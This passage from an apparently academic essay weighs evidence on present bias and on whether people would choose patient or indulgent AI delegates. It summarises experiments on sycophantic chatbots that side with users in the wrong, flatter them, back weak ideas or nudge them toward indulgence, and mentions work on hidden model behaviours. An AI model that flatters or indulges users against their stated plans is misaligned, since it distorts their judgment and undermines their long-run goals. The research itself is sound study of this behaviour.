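Asking the student on Sunday whether they will study is a crude test, because anyone with a β̂ above about 0.77 will say yes. Experiments ask about amounts instead. Suppose people say that they want to do 100 typing tasks next week, predict that they will choose to do 95 when the day comes, and then choose 90. They fell 10 tasks short of what they wanted and foresaw 5 of those, or about half of their bias. In the model, the share that a person foresees is

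(1 − β̂) / (1 − β).

The student with a β of 0.7 predicts skipping an ordinary Tuesday, and becomes willing to pay for help, only once this share reaches 77 percent.

Researchers usually reward people for accurately predicting their own behavior, but the reward can distort the measurement. People may work harder to make their prediction come true if the reward is large, which turns the prediction into a commitment device, and may answer carelessly if it is tiny.

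Researchers can also infer how much bias people perceive in themselves from what they would pay to change their own later incentives, as the gym study did with rewards for each visit. To measure the bias people miss, researchers still have to observe how people behave.

### Tedious work

In *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) asked 100 participants over seven weeks how many transcription tasks they would do at various wages, either immediately or on later dates. Participants chose 10 to 12 percent fewer tasks when the work was immediate, which implies a present-bias parameter β of 0.83. Participants also predicted their future choices. Augenblick and Rabin compared these predictions with the actual choices and estimate that participants foresaw at most 24 percent of their bias, so β̂, the β they expected of themselves, was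 at least 0.96.

A student with these values would study on an ordinary Tuesday. On Sunday, they would predict that they would also study on a tired evening, when the effort of studying is 12, because they would expect to value the benefit at about 12.5. When the tired evening came, they would value it at 10.8 and skip. They would therefore pay nothing for a patient delegate, even though they needed one on every tired evening.

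People in the experiment also wanted 4 to 12 percent fewer tasks when asked just after working than just before. If planning to study works the same way, a student who makes the week's plan when fresh will commit to more studying than one who makes it after an evening of studying. A patient delegate would then enforce a plan that depends partly on when it asked the student to make it.

Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, found more foresight in a similar experiment over three consecutive days. They varied the timing of work and payment separately to estimate present bias for each. For work, they estimate a β of 0.70 and a β̂ of 0.80, so people foresaw about two thirds of their bias. These are also the values of the student who pays nothing if every Tuesday is ordinary and 0.35 a week if half are tiring. But the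 analysis covers only 80 people, too few to rule out either complete foresight or none.

One reason for the difference may be that Cerrone and colleagues asked people to predict their choices a day ahead, while earlier experiments left a week between sessions. People can more easily predict how they will feel tomorrow than in a week. This suggests that users may see more need for a delegate's help when planning the next day than when planning the next month.

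People may also predict others' present bias better than their own. Cerrone and colleagues discuss a 2024 experiment by the economist Fedyk in which participants had a β between 0.82 and 0.86. They predicted no present bias for themselves, but their predictions about others implied a β of 0.87, close to the true value. So a student who sees no use for a patient delegate might still recommend one to a roommate.

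### Phone use

People seem to know their weakness for phones much better. For *Digital Addiction* (*American Economic Review*, 2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited American adults in the spring of 2020 through advertisements that didn't mention phones or social media. An app recorded participants' screen time. The analysis covers 1,933 people, who at the start spent an average of 153 minutes a day on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

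The researchers randomly gave some participants a tool for setting their own daily limit on each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day. A further random draw determined whether users who reached a limit could extend it at once, after a wait of 2 to 20 minutes, or not at all. Separately, the researchers offered a random quarter of participants a bonus of $50 for every hour by which they reduced their average daily use over three weeks, which works out to $2.50 for each hour avoided.

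In three of the surveys, participants saw their average use over the previous three weeks and predicted their use over the next three. Those with neither the tool nor the bonus underestimated their later use by 6.1 minutes a day, or about 4 percent.

Most use has nothing to do with temptation, so that error is better compared with the effect of the limits, which reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day in the first three weeks. If the limits removed all temptation, then temptation had added those 24.3 minutes, and participants failed to foresee 6.1 of them. On this basis, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimate that participants underestimated temptation by about 25 percent. If the limits removed only part of the temptation, participants foresaw an even larger share of it.

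But the reminders of past use probably helped. A person can repeat last month's figure without understanding why it is so high, and few people outside an experiment check it before making a plan.

By the end of the study, 78 percent of participants with the tool still had limits that would have reduced their original use. After trying it for three weeks, they were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep it for another three. About 58 percent would pay something, and 20 percent would pay more than $10. The researchers estimated the loss from overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, roughly the average amount participants would pay to keep the tool.

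Before the experiment, only 23 percent of participants had been moderately or very interested in setting limits, and only 5 percent of those surveyed already used an app for this. Stated interest therefore poorly predicted how many people would use limits once they had them. But the surveys walked participants through choosing limits that matched their ideal use, and Allcott, Gentzkow and Song expect that the tool would have had less effect without this guidance. An AI delegate could also help its users choose limits that match their ideal use.

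The limits would have cut use by 53 minutes a day if people had always kept to them, but over 12 weeks they cut it by only 22 minutes a day, mainly because people extended them. About 12 of those 22 minutes went to other apps on the same phone. A patient delegate faces the same problem when users can switch to a rival assistant with one tap.

The study attributes 31 percent of use, or 48 minutes a day, to self-control problems. This is about twice the immediate effect of the limits because using the apps today makes people want them more later. After the bonus ended, people who had received it used the apps 19 minutes a day less than others for the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less for the three weeks after.

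Participants foresaw this habit almost exactly, yet they hardly acted on it. Someone who knows that a bonus is coming can make it easier to earn by cutting down beforehand. Participants had three weeks' notice, but their response was only about 12 percent of what the model predicts for people who take habits fully into account. Accurate survey answers may therefore overstate how much foresight people use in their decisions.

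Participants also differed widely from the averages. The Hamilton Project's 2026 brief reports that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. The data come from the start of the pandemic, before short videos spread across these platforms, and people may be worse at predicting how long they will spend on newer features.

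### Borrowing, and what experience teaches

Payday loans are small, expensive loans that fall due on the borrower's next payday, and many customers borrow again soon after repaying. Heidhues and Kőszegi cited calibrations that could explain this only if borrowers were partially naive. In *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (2022), Allcott, Kim and colleagues tested this by asking borrowers how likely they were to borrow again within eight weeks and comparing the answers with whether they did. The sample was 1,205 customers of a large lender in Indiana, according to J-PAL's *Understanding Borrowers' Decisions*.

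The least experienced quarter of borrowers underestimated how likely they were to borrow again, while the other three quarters were right on average. The researchers had consulted 103 experts on payday lending and behavioral economics, who expected the typical borrower to be far too optimistic.

Borrowers would also pay a premium for an incentive to avoid future loans. Allcott and colleagues show that this implies that borrowers saw a conflict between their plans and their later choices. In the paper's model, banning payday loans would make borrowers worse off, but limiting repeat loans might help them repay at a pace closer to their long-run plans. These borrowers know they will probably lapse, want help, and lapse anyway, so they would be natural customers for a patient delegate.

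Borrowers can be right on average even if many of them are wrong individually, because the errors of optimists and pessimists can cancel out. The comparison also doesn't prove that people learn foresight from experience, since those who keep borrowing may have differed from the others from the start.

The table sets these estimates side by side. They rest on different models, so only large differences between them mean much.

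| Behavior | People studied | How much of their bias people foresaw |
|---|---|---|
| Typing tasks over seven weeks | 100 | At most 24% |
| Typing tasks over three days | 80 | About two thirds, very uncertain |
| Phone use, with reminders of past use | 1,933 | About 75% |
| Repeat payday borrowing | 1,205 | Predictions correct on average, except among the least experienced quarter |

Familiarity could explain much of this pattern. Few people have typed meaningless characters for money before, while phone users and repeat borrowers have lapsed many times in the same way. But familiarity doesn't always help. The gym members overestimated their attendance even though they had past visits to go by, and the pawnshop customers in Mexico City were far too confident of recovering their valuables.

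Whether users foresee their lapses also depends on the kind of behavior, partly because there is sometimes little bias to foresee. *The Conceptual Foundations of Self-Control and its Link to Impulsivity and Attention* (Cobb-Clark, Silva-Goncalves and colleagues, 2026) cites reviews that put β between 0.91 and 0.97 for money and between 0.64 and 0.86 for other things. This fits O'Donoghue and Rabin's warning against applying the model to payments.

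Cerrone and colleagues found that people with a strong bias over work also tended to have one over money (correlation 0.77). The biases they perceived in themselves were much less closely related (0.30). The same user might welcome a patient delegate for savings and refuse one for studying, so a company can't learn much from asking new users a single general question about their self-control.

Most people are new to AI delegates, so they may fail to foresee their own lapses, as the inexperienced borrowers did. Users who know how often they skip studying now may not know how often they will skip it once an assistant can arrange a pleasant evening in seconds.

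### What people do with their own record

If experience improves foresight, a delegate could speed this up by showing users their past lapses. Breig, Gibson and Shrader (2020), in *Why Do We Procrastinate?*, tested whether such feedback makes people want commitment. One morning in each of two weeks, participants divided typing tasks between later that day and two days afterwards. They could make the division binding by taking on extra tasks. Otherwise they could change it that evening. At the start of the second week, the researchers told some participants how much work they had put off and how well they had predicted their bedtimes.

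Among people who had put off work in the first week, this information increased demand for commitment. In the gym study, similar information made members less likely to accept contracts to exercise more, perhaps because breaking one cost $80. Breig and colleagues instead offered to make a decision final, which appeals more to people who expect that they would otherwise reverse it.

The information also led people to put off less work, which present bias alone can't explain. Someone who skips studying because the sofa is tempting will still find it tempting after seeing their record. Breig and colleagues conclude that some procrastination comes from optimism about time. People plan as if nothing unexpected will come up, then postpone the work when something does. Seeing their record helps them plan better.

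The researchers classify 25 percent of the procrastinators they informed as present-biased, 39 percent as too optimistic about time and 21 percent as both, while the rest fit neither explanation. These shares are rough because each person was compared with only one similar participant who had received no information, so chance differences between the two could put many participants in the wrong group. The average effects are better evidence that both present bias and overoptimism about time matter.

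A student who keeps overestimating their free time needs a plan with fewer study evenings, which a delegate could suggest after a few weeks of records. Blocking streaming at six to enforce the original plan would hold the student to a mistaken estimate. Such mistakes also complicate the measurement of β̂, since a person may fail to do what they predicted because they misjudged the week's demands rather than their own self-control.

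Even people who judge their own self-control accurately may not be the ones who want restraint. In Cobb-Clark and colleagues' four-session experiment with 443 adults, present bias was unrelated to demand for commitment, however either was measured, and to people's beliefs about their own self-control. People who rated their self-control highly were more likely to want commitment, the opposite of what one would expect if they wanted it only to prevent lapses. They may resemble Toussaert's participants, who expected to resist temptation but preferred not to face it. If so, the first buyers of patient delegates could be disciplined people who want self-control to be easier.

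### Not noticing what the assistant is doing

A user can understand their own impulses perfectly and still not notice that an assistant is strengthening them. Suppose a student has a β of 0.8 and knows it. On Tuesday, studying will be worth 10.4 to the student and an evening off will be worth 10, so the student expects to study and declines a patient delegate. At six o'clock that day, an indulgent assistant suggests just the right series, which raises the value of the evening off to 10.5. The student, whose prediction didn't account for the assistant, skips studying.

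Each of these two mistakes takes different information to correct. A naive student can learn from a record of skipped Tuesdays that they are more present-biased than they thought. The same record could mislead the student with the indulgent assistant, because that student may blame their own willpower for skips that the assistant's suggestions caused. Spending a few weeks with another assistant would help that student more.

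Research on sycophancy offers some evidence about what users notice, though it mostly concerns agreement and flattery rather than indulgence. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT, written between July and December 2025. Some users recognized sycophancy from stock phrases, such as praise for an ordinary question. Others tested for it. One person who relied on ChatGPT for a startup proposed deliberately weak business ideas, and it supported them all. Another pretended to be somebody else. Users also compared ChatGPT's answers with other models' answers, or reworded a question to see whether the answer changed.

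Once users noticed the affirmation, many tried to correct it, for instance by giving the model a more critical persona or rewording their requests. But some wanted it, especially those dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation. These users knew what the assistant was doing, and they were lapsing only if they had planned to manage without the affirmation.

The posts can't show how many users fail to notice sycophancy. Noshin and colleagues found the posts by searching for 73 words related to sycophancy, so their search was unlikely to include people who never noticed it. Nobody checked whether the answers that users complained about were too agreeable. In experiments, participants have judged sycophantic AI to be as objective as a franker version, which suggests that many people miss sycophancy when they aren't looking for it.

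Indulgence may be harder to catch with these methods. A trap works because the user knows the business idea is bad, and rewording a question works because the answer should stay the same. An assistant that orders dinner on request makes no false claim and doesn't contradict anything it said before. Users can only compare its behavior with what they asked for on Sunday, so they would notice indulgence more easily if the assistant kept that instruction visible.

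One of the Reddit users had health anxiety and knew that asking for statistics about illnesses made it worse. This person complained that ChatGPT supplied the figures without question and then offered more. Someone who can describe a lapse this precisely could also tell a patient delegate in advance how to respond to it.

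## Which AI assistants people choose after trying them

No known experiment has let people try both a patient and an indulgent AI delegate on their own savings, meals, studying or screen time and then choose which to keep, though this would be the most direct way to learn which they want. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which people tried chatbots that agreed with them to different degrees, then rated the chatbots or chose between them. These chatbots gave advice and opinions but made no choices for users.

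### Close to a direct test

In the experiment for *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people delegated choices to AI with money at stake, but the choices were about risk rather than time. The 296 participants chose between lotteries and described their preferences in a written prompt. One AI agent worked from the prompt and another from the person's past choices. For the student, the prompt would correspond to Sunday's instruction and the past choices to a record of skipped Tuesdays. In the lottery experiment, though, both were meant to capture the same preferences. A version about studying would need to test which agent people want when the prompt and past choices conflict.

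Other researchers have measured language models' patience without asking users what they want. *EconEvals* (2025) had models choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after a month, six months, a year or five years. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) introduces GoalPref-Bench, a set of 250 scenarios in which a user's long-term goal conflicts with something they strongly prefer now. A company could use such tests to measure how patient its delegate is, but not to find out whether anyone would buy it.

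*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) defines a kind of sycophancy in which the AI encourages indulgence. A user asks for advice on two options, one satisfying now but worse in the long run, the other requiring restraint but clearly better later. By definition, the user describes both neutrally and shows no preference. The sycophantic answer recommends the first, with a justification such as "you deserve it". The AI is therefore supplying an impulse rather than giving in to one the user expressed, as when an assistant suggests an appealing series to a student who was about to study.

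Tools that limit screen use come closer to patient delegates, although most involve no AI. *SwitchTube* (2026) reports that people tolerate weak limits, such as those in Apple's Screen Time, but easily get around them. The paper adds that strict limits help people reach their goals but often frustrate them enough to abandon the tool. A fair trial of patient delegates would therefore have to run long enough to show who stops using them.

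### An AI that takes the user's side in a quarrel

The best-known experiments on agreeable chatbots concern conflicts between people. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by showing that ordinary models tend to side with the user. They gave 11 models descriptions of disputes from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the writer's actions in 51 percent of cases.

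They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in such a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real past conflict of their own with an AI for eight turns. The table gives the effect of the sycophantic AI compared with the critical one, on seven-point scales.

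| | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, supposed author varied (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Across the experiments, people rated the sycophantic AI's replies as 9 to 15 percent better than the critical ones. In the first and third experiments, they trusted its competence and integrity 6 to 9 percent more. They also said they were 13 percent more likely to return to it with similar questions. Cheng and colleagues conclude that companies have little reason to make models less sycophantic, because sycophancy brings users back even though it distorts their judgment.

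Most users don't seem to see choosing a sycophantic AI as a trade-off. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, said that users know models flatter them but don't realize that the flattery is making them more self-centered and morally dogmatic (Stanford University, 2026). If users are unaware of these effects, their preference for the sycophantic AI is poor evidence that they would accept them.

In the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues compared two extreme versions of GPT-4o. They told one to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. People may have preferred the first mainly because the second condemned them. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline, and explain that participants often took "neutral" replies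 as quiet approval. Participants also did not choose between the two versions. In the live experiment, each person talked to only one and then said how likely they were to use it again.

### Choosing among three assistants

For *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) built three assistants from the same model, with the same instructions about tone. The sycophantic one affirmed the user's views. The neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides, and a second pass through the model removed any remaining praise from its answers. The challenging one questioned the user's reasoning and offered counterarguments.

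In the choice test, 500 American adults described a personal situation on which they wanted advice. They had a three-turn conversation with each of three assistants, without knowing which was which, and picked the one they would most want to keep talking to. The sycophantic assistant was chosen by 54.6 percent, compared with the third expected if all were equally popular. The test statistic reported by Ibrahim and colleagues implies that the other two got about 25 and 20 percent. The order of the conversations and the topic made no significant difference.

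People who picked the sycophantic assistant were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, and more likely than those who picked the challenging assistant to say that it was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice, and people who picked the challenging assistant more often said that it gave the most objective advice. A majority therefore chose the sycophantic assistant for how the conversation felt, while a large minority chose a different one even though nothing was at stake for them.

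In a separate three-week experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to one of the three assistants or to a control group without AI. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations about situations in which they might be acting unwisely. Some of the suggested topics, such as neglecting sleep or relying on unhealthy ways of coping, resemble the student's problem. People with the sycophantic assistant felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and were more inclined to act on the advice. The feeling of being understood grew over the three weeks, even though the assistant had no memory of earlier conversations.

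The downsides were small and appeared outside the conversations with the AI. Compared with the neutral group, people with the sycophantic assistant were less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent just as much time with them. The gap between their inclination to take personal problems to friends and family and their inclination to take them to the AI also narrowed by 0.37 points. Users would have trouble noticing such effects and would be unlikely to attribute them to a chatbot.

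Besides ratings, the trial recorded whether people kept talking to their assistants. About 84 percent of people with an assistant completed all 12 conversations. People liked the neutral and challenging assistants less, but dropout did not differ significantly between the groups. A $10 bonus for finishing probably kept many of them going, so this is weak evidence that they would have stayed without it. Still, this modest reward seems to have been enough to outweigh the less pleasant conversation.

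### More agreement than usual

However, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that people don't always want an AI more when it agrees with them more. They gave about 1,500 American adults ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger or how to estimate a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then discussed some decisions for up to four minutes each with a chatbot designed to behave like ChatGPT, and others with a more sycophantic version told to help them feel confident in their leaning. They made the remaining decisions without AI.

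Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, with 62 percent of the considerations it raised supporting the user's leaning, compared with 77 percent for the other version. After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot on five-point scales and said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later conversation. The researchers carried out one of these requests for 1 percent of participants, so each request had a small chance of taking effect.

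| Effect on | More sycophantic version instead of ordinary one | GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (average 3.52) | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment (average 3.51) | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Wanting the same chatbot again (average 65%) | −1.5 percentage points | +5.3 percentage points |

Extra sycophancy had tiny effects, and its effect on whether people wanted to use the chatbot again could be due to chance. People in these tasks therefore probably didn't want much more sycophancy than they already got. The difference between the newer and older model had over three times as large an effect on whether they wanted to use the chatbot again, so participants cared more about which model they were using than about how much it supported their leaning.

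Conlon and Schwardmann also checked whether companies are supplying more sycophancy over time. They sent the experiment's 60 standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and counted the considerations for and against the user's leaning in each first reply. All 54 models raised more considerations in favor than against, but all were less sycophantic than the experiment's more sycophantic version. The models showed a slight upward trend since 2024, too small to distinguish from chance. At that rate, they would take about ten years to reach that version's level. The comparison dates from May 2026, so it leaves out the newest models. It also covers only first replies, and models often give way later when a user pushes back.

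In this experiment, talking to a sycophantic AI did not make people follow their first leaning more closely. The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap in choices between people leaning in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, although 82 percent of 249 experts surveyed had predicted that the gap would widen. The chatbot seems to have raised enough overlooked points to outweigh its bias, and it also made people more accurate on questions with a right answer. The more sycophantic version left the gap roughly unchanged.

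Two of the 30 tasks compared money now with money later. In one, people divided $2 between now and next week, with 2 percent interest on whatever they delayed. In the other, they said what payment today would be worth as much to them as $100 in six months. The ordinary chatbot did not significantly widen the gap in either task. This offers some hope that even an agreeable adviser can make an impatient person reconsider. But the effect works in both directions, so the adviser may also make someone who was leaning toward saving slightly less sure. An indulgent delegate that simply orders the food would not point out anything the person had overlooked.

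### Where approval levels off

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of one model. An "objective" version put accuracy first and changed its position only if the user gave a good reason. The baseline had no special instructions. A soft-sycophantic version was supportive but could still criticize gently, and a hard-sycophantic one agreed with users even when the facts contradicted them. In one study, 200 people discussed policies such as a four-day workweek with one of the versions. In another, 198 people used one to get feedback on emails they had written.

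On factual questions where a simulated user kept pressing for another answer, the objective version was right 81.9 percent of the time, the baseline 59.6 percent and the hard-sycophantic version 8.7 percent. Yet participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the baseline. They rated neither sycophantic version significantly above the baseline. The quality of their finished emails did not differ significantly between versions, so in that task users of the objective version had a less pleasant experience with no visible benefit.

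Each version had only about 50 users per study, so Naveed and Fain could have missed small differences. But their results fit a pattern in which people like an AI more as it becomes more agreeable, up to about the level of ordinary chatbots, after which more agreeableness doesn't change how much they like it. That pattern would reconcile most of the other findings.

| Study | Subject | Assistants compared | Measure of preference | Result |
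|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Conflicts with other people | Endorses or condemns the user | Ratings after one reply or conversation | Endorsing AI rated higher |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Personal situations | Sycophantic, neutral, challenging | Choice after a short trial; ratings over three weeks | Sycophantic AI preferred in both |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | 30 decision tasks | Ordinary or more sycophantic | Ratings; a choice that might count | Ordinary AI slightly preferred |
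| Naveed and Fain | Policies and emails | Objective, ordinary, two sycophantic versions | Ratings | Objective AI rated lower, no clear difference among the rest |

Users preferred sycophancy in the experiments that compared it with something less agreeable than an ordinary chatbot, but slightly disliked it in the one that made an ordinary chatbot more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have set their models near the level of sycophancy that users like best. OpenAI withdrew a 2025 update to GPT-4o as too flattering, which suggests that companies can exceed that level.

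The choice of comparison may also explain part of the harm that Cheng and colleagues observed, since their critical AI may have made people more contrite. In an additional study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a single conversation with the sycophantic assistant did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more than a conversation with the neutral assistant did. This does not contradict the earlier experiments, because they measured blame and perspective-taking in this study rather than willingness to apologize.

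People's preferences probably also depend on the subject. Someone estimating a tax bill has little use for an adviser who supports a wrong guess, while someone who has quarreled with a sister may want sympathy more than advice. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a small experiment on problem-solving, novices tried two chatbots and rated the less sycophantic one higher for offering alternative ideas and helping them improve. One participant said that the sycophantic chatbot does what people say they want, while the other "figures out what you actually want". But even on technical problems, people can penalize an AI for a correct answer. Another participant marked the less sycophantic chatbot down as unreliable because it had contradicted a mistaken theory.

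The student's Tuesday request could be more like the tax bill or more like the quarrel, depending on the student. Ordering dinner and queuing a series are practical matters, and refusing to do them implies no moral judgment. But a tired person who asks for an evening off may also want to hear that they deserve one.

Differences in how researchers measured preference explain less. People's choices agreed with their ratings both in the decision-task experiment, where the choice was incentivized, and in the three-week trial, where they chose among three assistants. But neither choice committed people to much. One had a small chance of affecting a four-minute conversation, and the other was a question about which assistant they would like to continue with after three turns.

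Participants in the three-week trial felt more understood as time went on, so the trial gives no sign that people tire of being agreed with. But they used only one assistant, and the people who compared three had not used any of them for long. Collina and colleagues' model of competition assumes that users know how well each AI would serve them, and none of these experiments gave people enough time to learn this.

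### A choice made on the spot

All of these preferences come from people who had just finished a conversation, which is like asking the student on Tuesday. Suppose feeling understood is worth 10 to a user during the conversation, and franker advice would be worth 13 later. With a β of 0.7, a user choosing an assistant for a conversation that is about to start values the advice at only 9.1 and picks the sycophantic assistant. If the user chose on Sunday for a conversation on Tuesday, β would discount both benefits, and the user would prefer the franker assistant by 2.1 (9.1 to 7).

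Another user might assign feeling understood a value of 14 and would choose the sycophantic assistant on either day. Both users would be among the 54.6 percent, along with people who chose it only because they had not noticed its drawbacks. Only the first user would want a franker assistant if they could choose in advance.

A result from Ibrahim and colleagues hints at such a reversal. Before any conversation, they asked 228 people to imagine discussing a personal situation, some with an AI and others with someone close to them, and to say what kinds of support would matter. Care and validation mattered much less to the group imagining an AI, while practical advice mattered equally to both groups. Yet when other participants chose an assistant after trying three, many chose the one that made them feel understood. Present bias could explain the difference, but people may also have discovered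 that they enjoyed something they hadn't expected from a machine. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to ask the same people before and after a trial.

The reasons people gave bear on how a patient delegate should behave. If they avoid the challenging assistant because it is harder to talk to, they will probably also dislike a delegate that argues with them or makes them type out a reason before it orders dinner. That effort is what would discourage them from overriding their long-run plans, so it could make a delegate both effective and unpopular.

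A friendly manner may not solve this problem. When Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of replies in one experiment, a warm, human-like style had no significant effect on how good people thought the reply was or whether they would return. The substance of the reply mattered more. In research on political conversations, described in PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, people enjoyed sycophantic chatbots mainly for the validation, but their attitudes became more extreme mainly because the chatbots presented one-sided facts. This suggests that the two can be separated, so a patient delegate could acknowledge that the student has had a hard day and still keep to Sunday's plan. The experiments don't show whether users would feel understood by such a delegate or merely refused.

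Users may also have stronger impulses when dealing with an AI than with a person. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence makes consumers more impatient* describes experiments by Yuanyuan Li and colleagues on the idea that people associate computers with speed, so using one makes later waits feel longer. If this carries over to AI delegates, a student might find it harder to accept "not until tomorrow" from software than from a roommate.

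People might put up with a delegate that sometimes refuses their requests if it handles their travel and paperwork better than its rivals do, since participants in the decision tasks cared more about having the newer model than about how much it supported them. The delegate would keep this advantage only until a rival offered the same skills without the refusals.

Delegates that work in the background are the least like anything tested in these experiments. If a delegate moves part of a salary into savings before the user sees the money, they have no conversation in which the user could feel contradicted, so a more agreeable assistant has no advantage at that moment. Users' dislike of being challenged is therefore a greater obstacle for a delegate that helps with studying or eating than for one that helps with saving.

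## What ratings, repeat use and stated wishes reveal

Companies can rarely ask users to live with two assistants and then choose, so they mostly infer what users want from how long users stay, whether they come back and which answers they approve of. Supporters of patient delegates think such data misrepresents people who act in the moment against their own plans. Those who want to leave the decision to the user can reply, with Sugden, that the self who plans has no special authority over the self who acts. The pessimistic view takes no side and predicts that companies will go by whatever they can count and profit from.

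### Longer visits that are worth less

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of platform use, four numbers determine the outcome. The user's forward-looking self decides whether to open the platform and can end a visit when the impulsive self loses interest.

- v is the average value of an item to the forward-looking self while that self is still interested.
- W is the value of the time that an item takes up.
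- q is the chance, after each item, that the forward-looking self wants another.
- p is the chance that an item draws the impulsive self on to the next one, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness.

A visit has two phases. In the first, the user goes through 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. In the second, the forward-looking self has had enough, but the impulsive self continues for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of these wastes time worth W. Therefore

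length of a visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the value would be negative, the user stays away. Suppose that v is 2 and W is 1.

| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Value of a visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| More interesting | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.75 | 0.5 | 5 | 3 |
| Very moreish | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 0 |
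| Extremely moreish | 0.75 | 0.9 | User stays away (13 if they came) | 0 (−5 if they came) |

In a model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a platform can lengthen visits from four items to eight by making its content either more interesting or harder to stop watching. The longer visits are worth 8 to the user in the first case and nothing in the second, but a platform that records only the length of visits can't tell which change it has made. If it keeps making content harder to stop watching because visits keep getting longer, the user will suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the longest visits a platform can get this way are exactly those that are worth nothing to the user.

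Some moreishness can still be good for users, because content that is hard to put down is often more enjoyable. If v = 2 + p, the user is best off when p is 0.5. Visits then last five items and are worth 5, compared with 4 when p is 0. But a platform that maximizes visit length would raise p to about 0.88, where visits last between 11 and 12 items and are worth nothing.

In this model, return visits are better evidence than long visits, because the forward-looking self decides whether to return. But they show only that a visit doesn't leave the user worse off, and only if the forward-looking self knows how long the impulsive self will carry on, as Kleinberg and colleagues assume. A naive user who believed that p was 0 would expect every visit to be worth 4, and would keep returning for 13-item visits that each left them 5 worse off.

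Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a browser plug-in that reordered content on the user's behalf would make the same mistakes as the platform if it learned only from the user's activity. An AI delegate that learned only from the user's habits would make them too. Instructions that the user gives in advance provide information that a record of their later behavior doesn't contain.

### The effort of correcting an algorithm

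Users can also try to teach an algorithm what they want by refusing content they don't want to see again. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) calculates how far ahead users must look for this to be worthwhile.

One of Shirali's examples is a listener who wants calm music while working but also likes a singer whose songs are distracting. The listener's forward-looking self decides whether to engage with a recommendation, the impulsive self determines for how long, and the algorithm recommends whatever it predicts will hold the listener longest. Playing the singer's songs is pleasant now but makes the algorithm more likely to recommend more of them. The listener can refuse them, giving up that pleasure to get calm music later.

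Suppose that a calm recommendation is worth 10 to the listener and a distracting one 8, and that so many other people like the singer that the algorithm recommends those songs by default. Refusing them pays off only if the listener's planning horizon, roughly the number of future recommendations that count in the decision, is longer than

10 / (10 − 8) = 5.

If the distracting songs were worth 9.5, the horizon would have to exceed 20. Listeners who don't look that far ahead accept everything, and the algorithm keeps recommending the singer as if that were their preference.

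A button for showing disinterest makes this easier, even if pressing it takes some effort, because the listener can tell the algorithm what they want without turning down every distracting song. If those songs hold the listener twice as long as calm ones and pressing the button takes 1 unit of effort, the horizon needed falls from 5 recommendations to 3.5.

Shirali's listener discounts the future but has no present bias when deciding whether to refuse. Adding present bias with a β of 0.7 would raise the horizon needed without the button from 5 to about 6.7. A naive listener might also keep planning to start refusing with the next song.

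The model also applies to chatbots. Shirali imagines a therapy chatbot whose affirming mode keeps people talking but delays their progress. To show that they wanted progress, users would have to keep turning down a pleasant conversation.

Users can tell an AI delegate this in a sentence. A student who says on Sunday that they don't want to watch series on weekdays has in effect pressed the button, at a time when doing so takes almost no effort. This works only if the delegate gives that statement more weight than what the student watches afterwards. Shirali assumes that the algorithm interprets every signal correctly and that users know what each option is worth to them, so real users may find steering harder than it is in the model.

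### Approval now and regret later

A rating is more deliberate than a click, but people usually give it on the spot. *Who's in Charge?* examined which Claude conversations users approved of, and whether those conversations could harm them.

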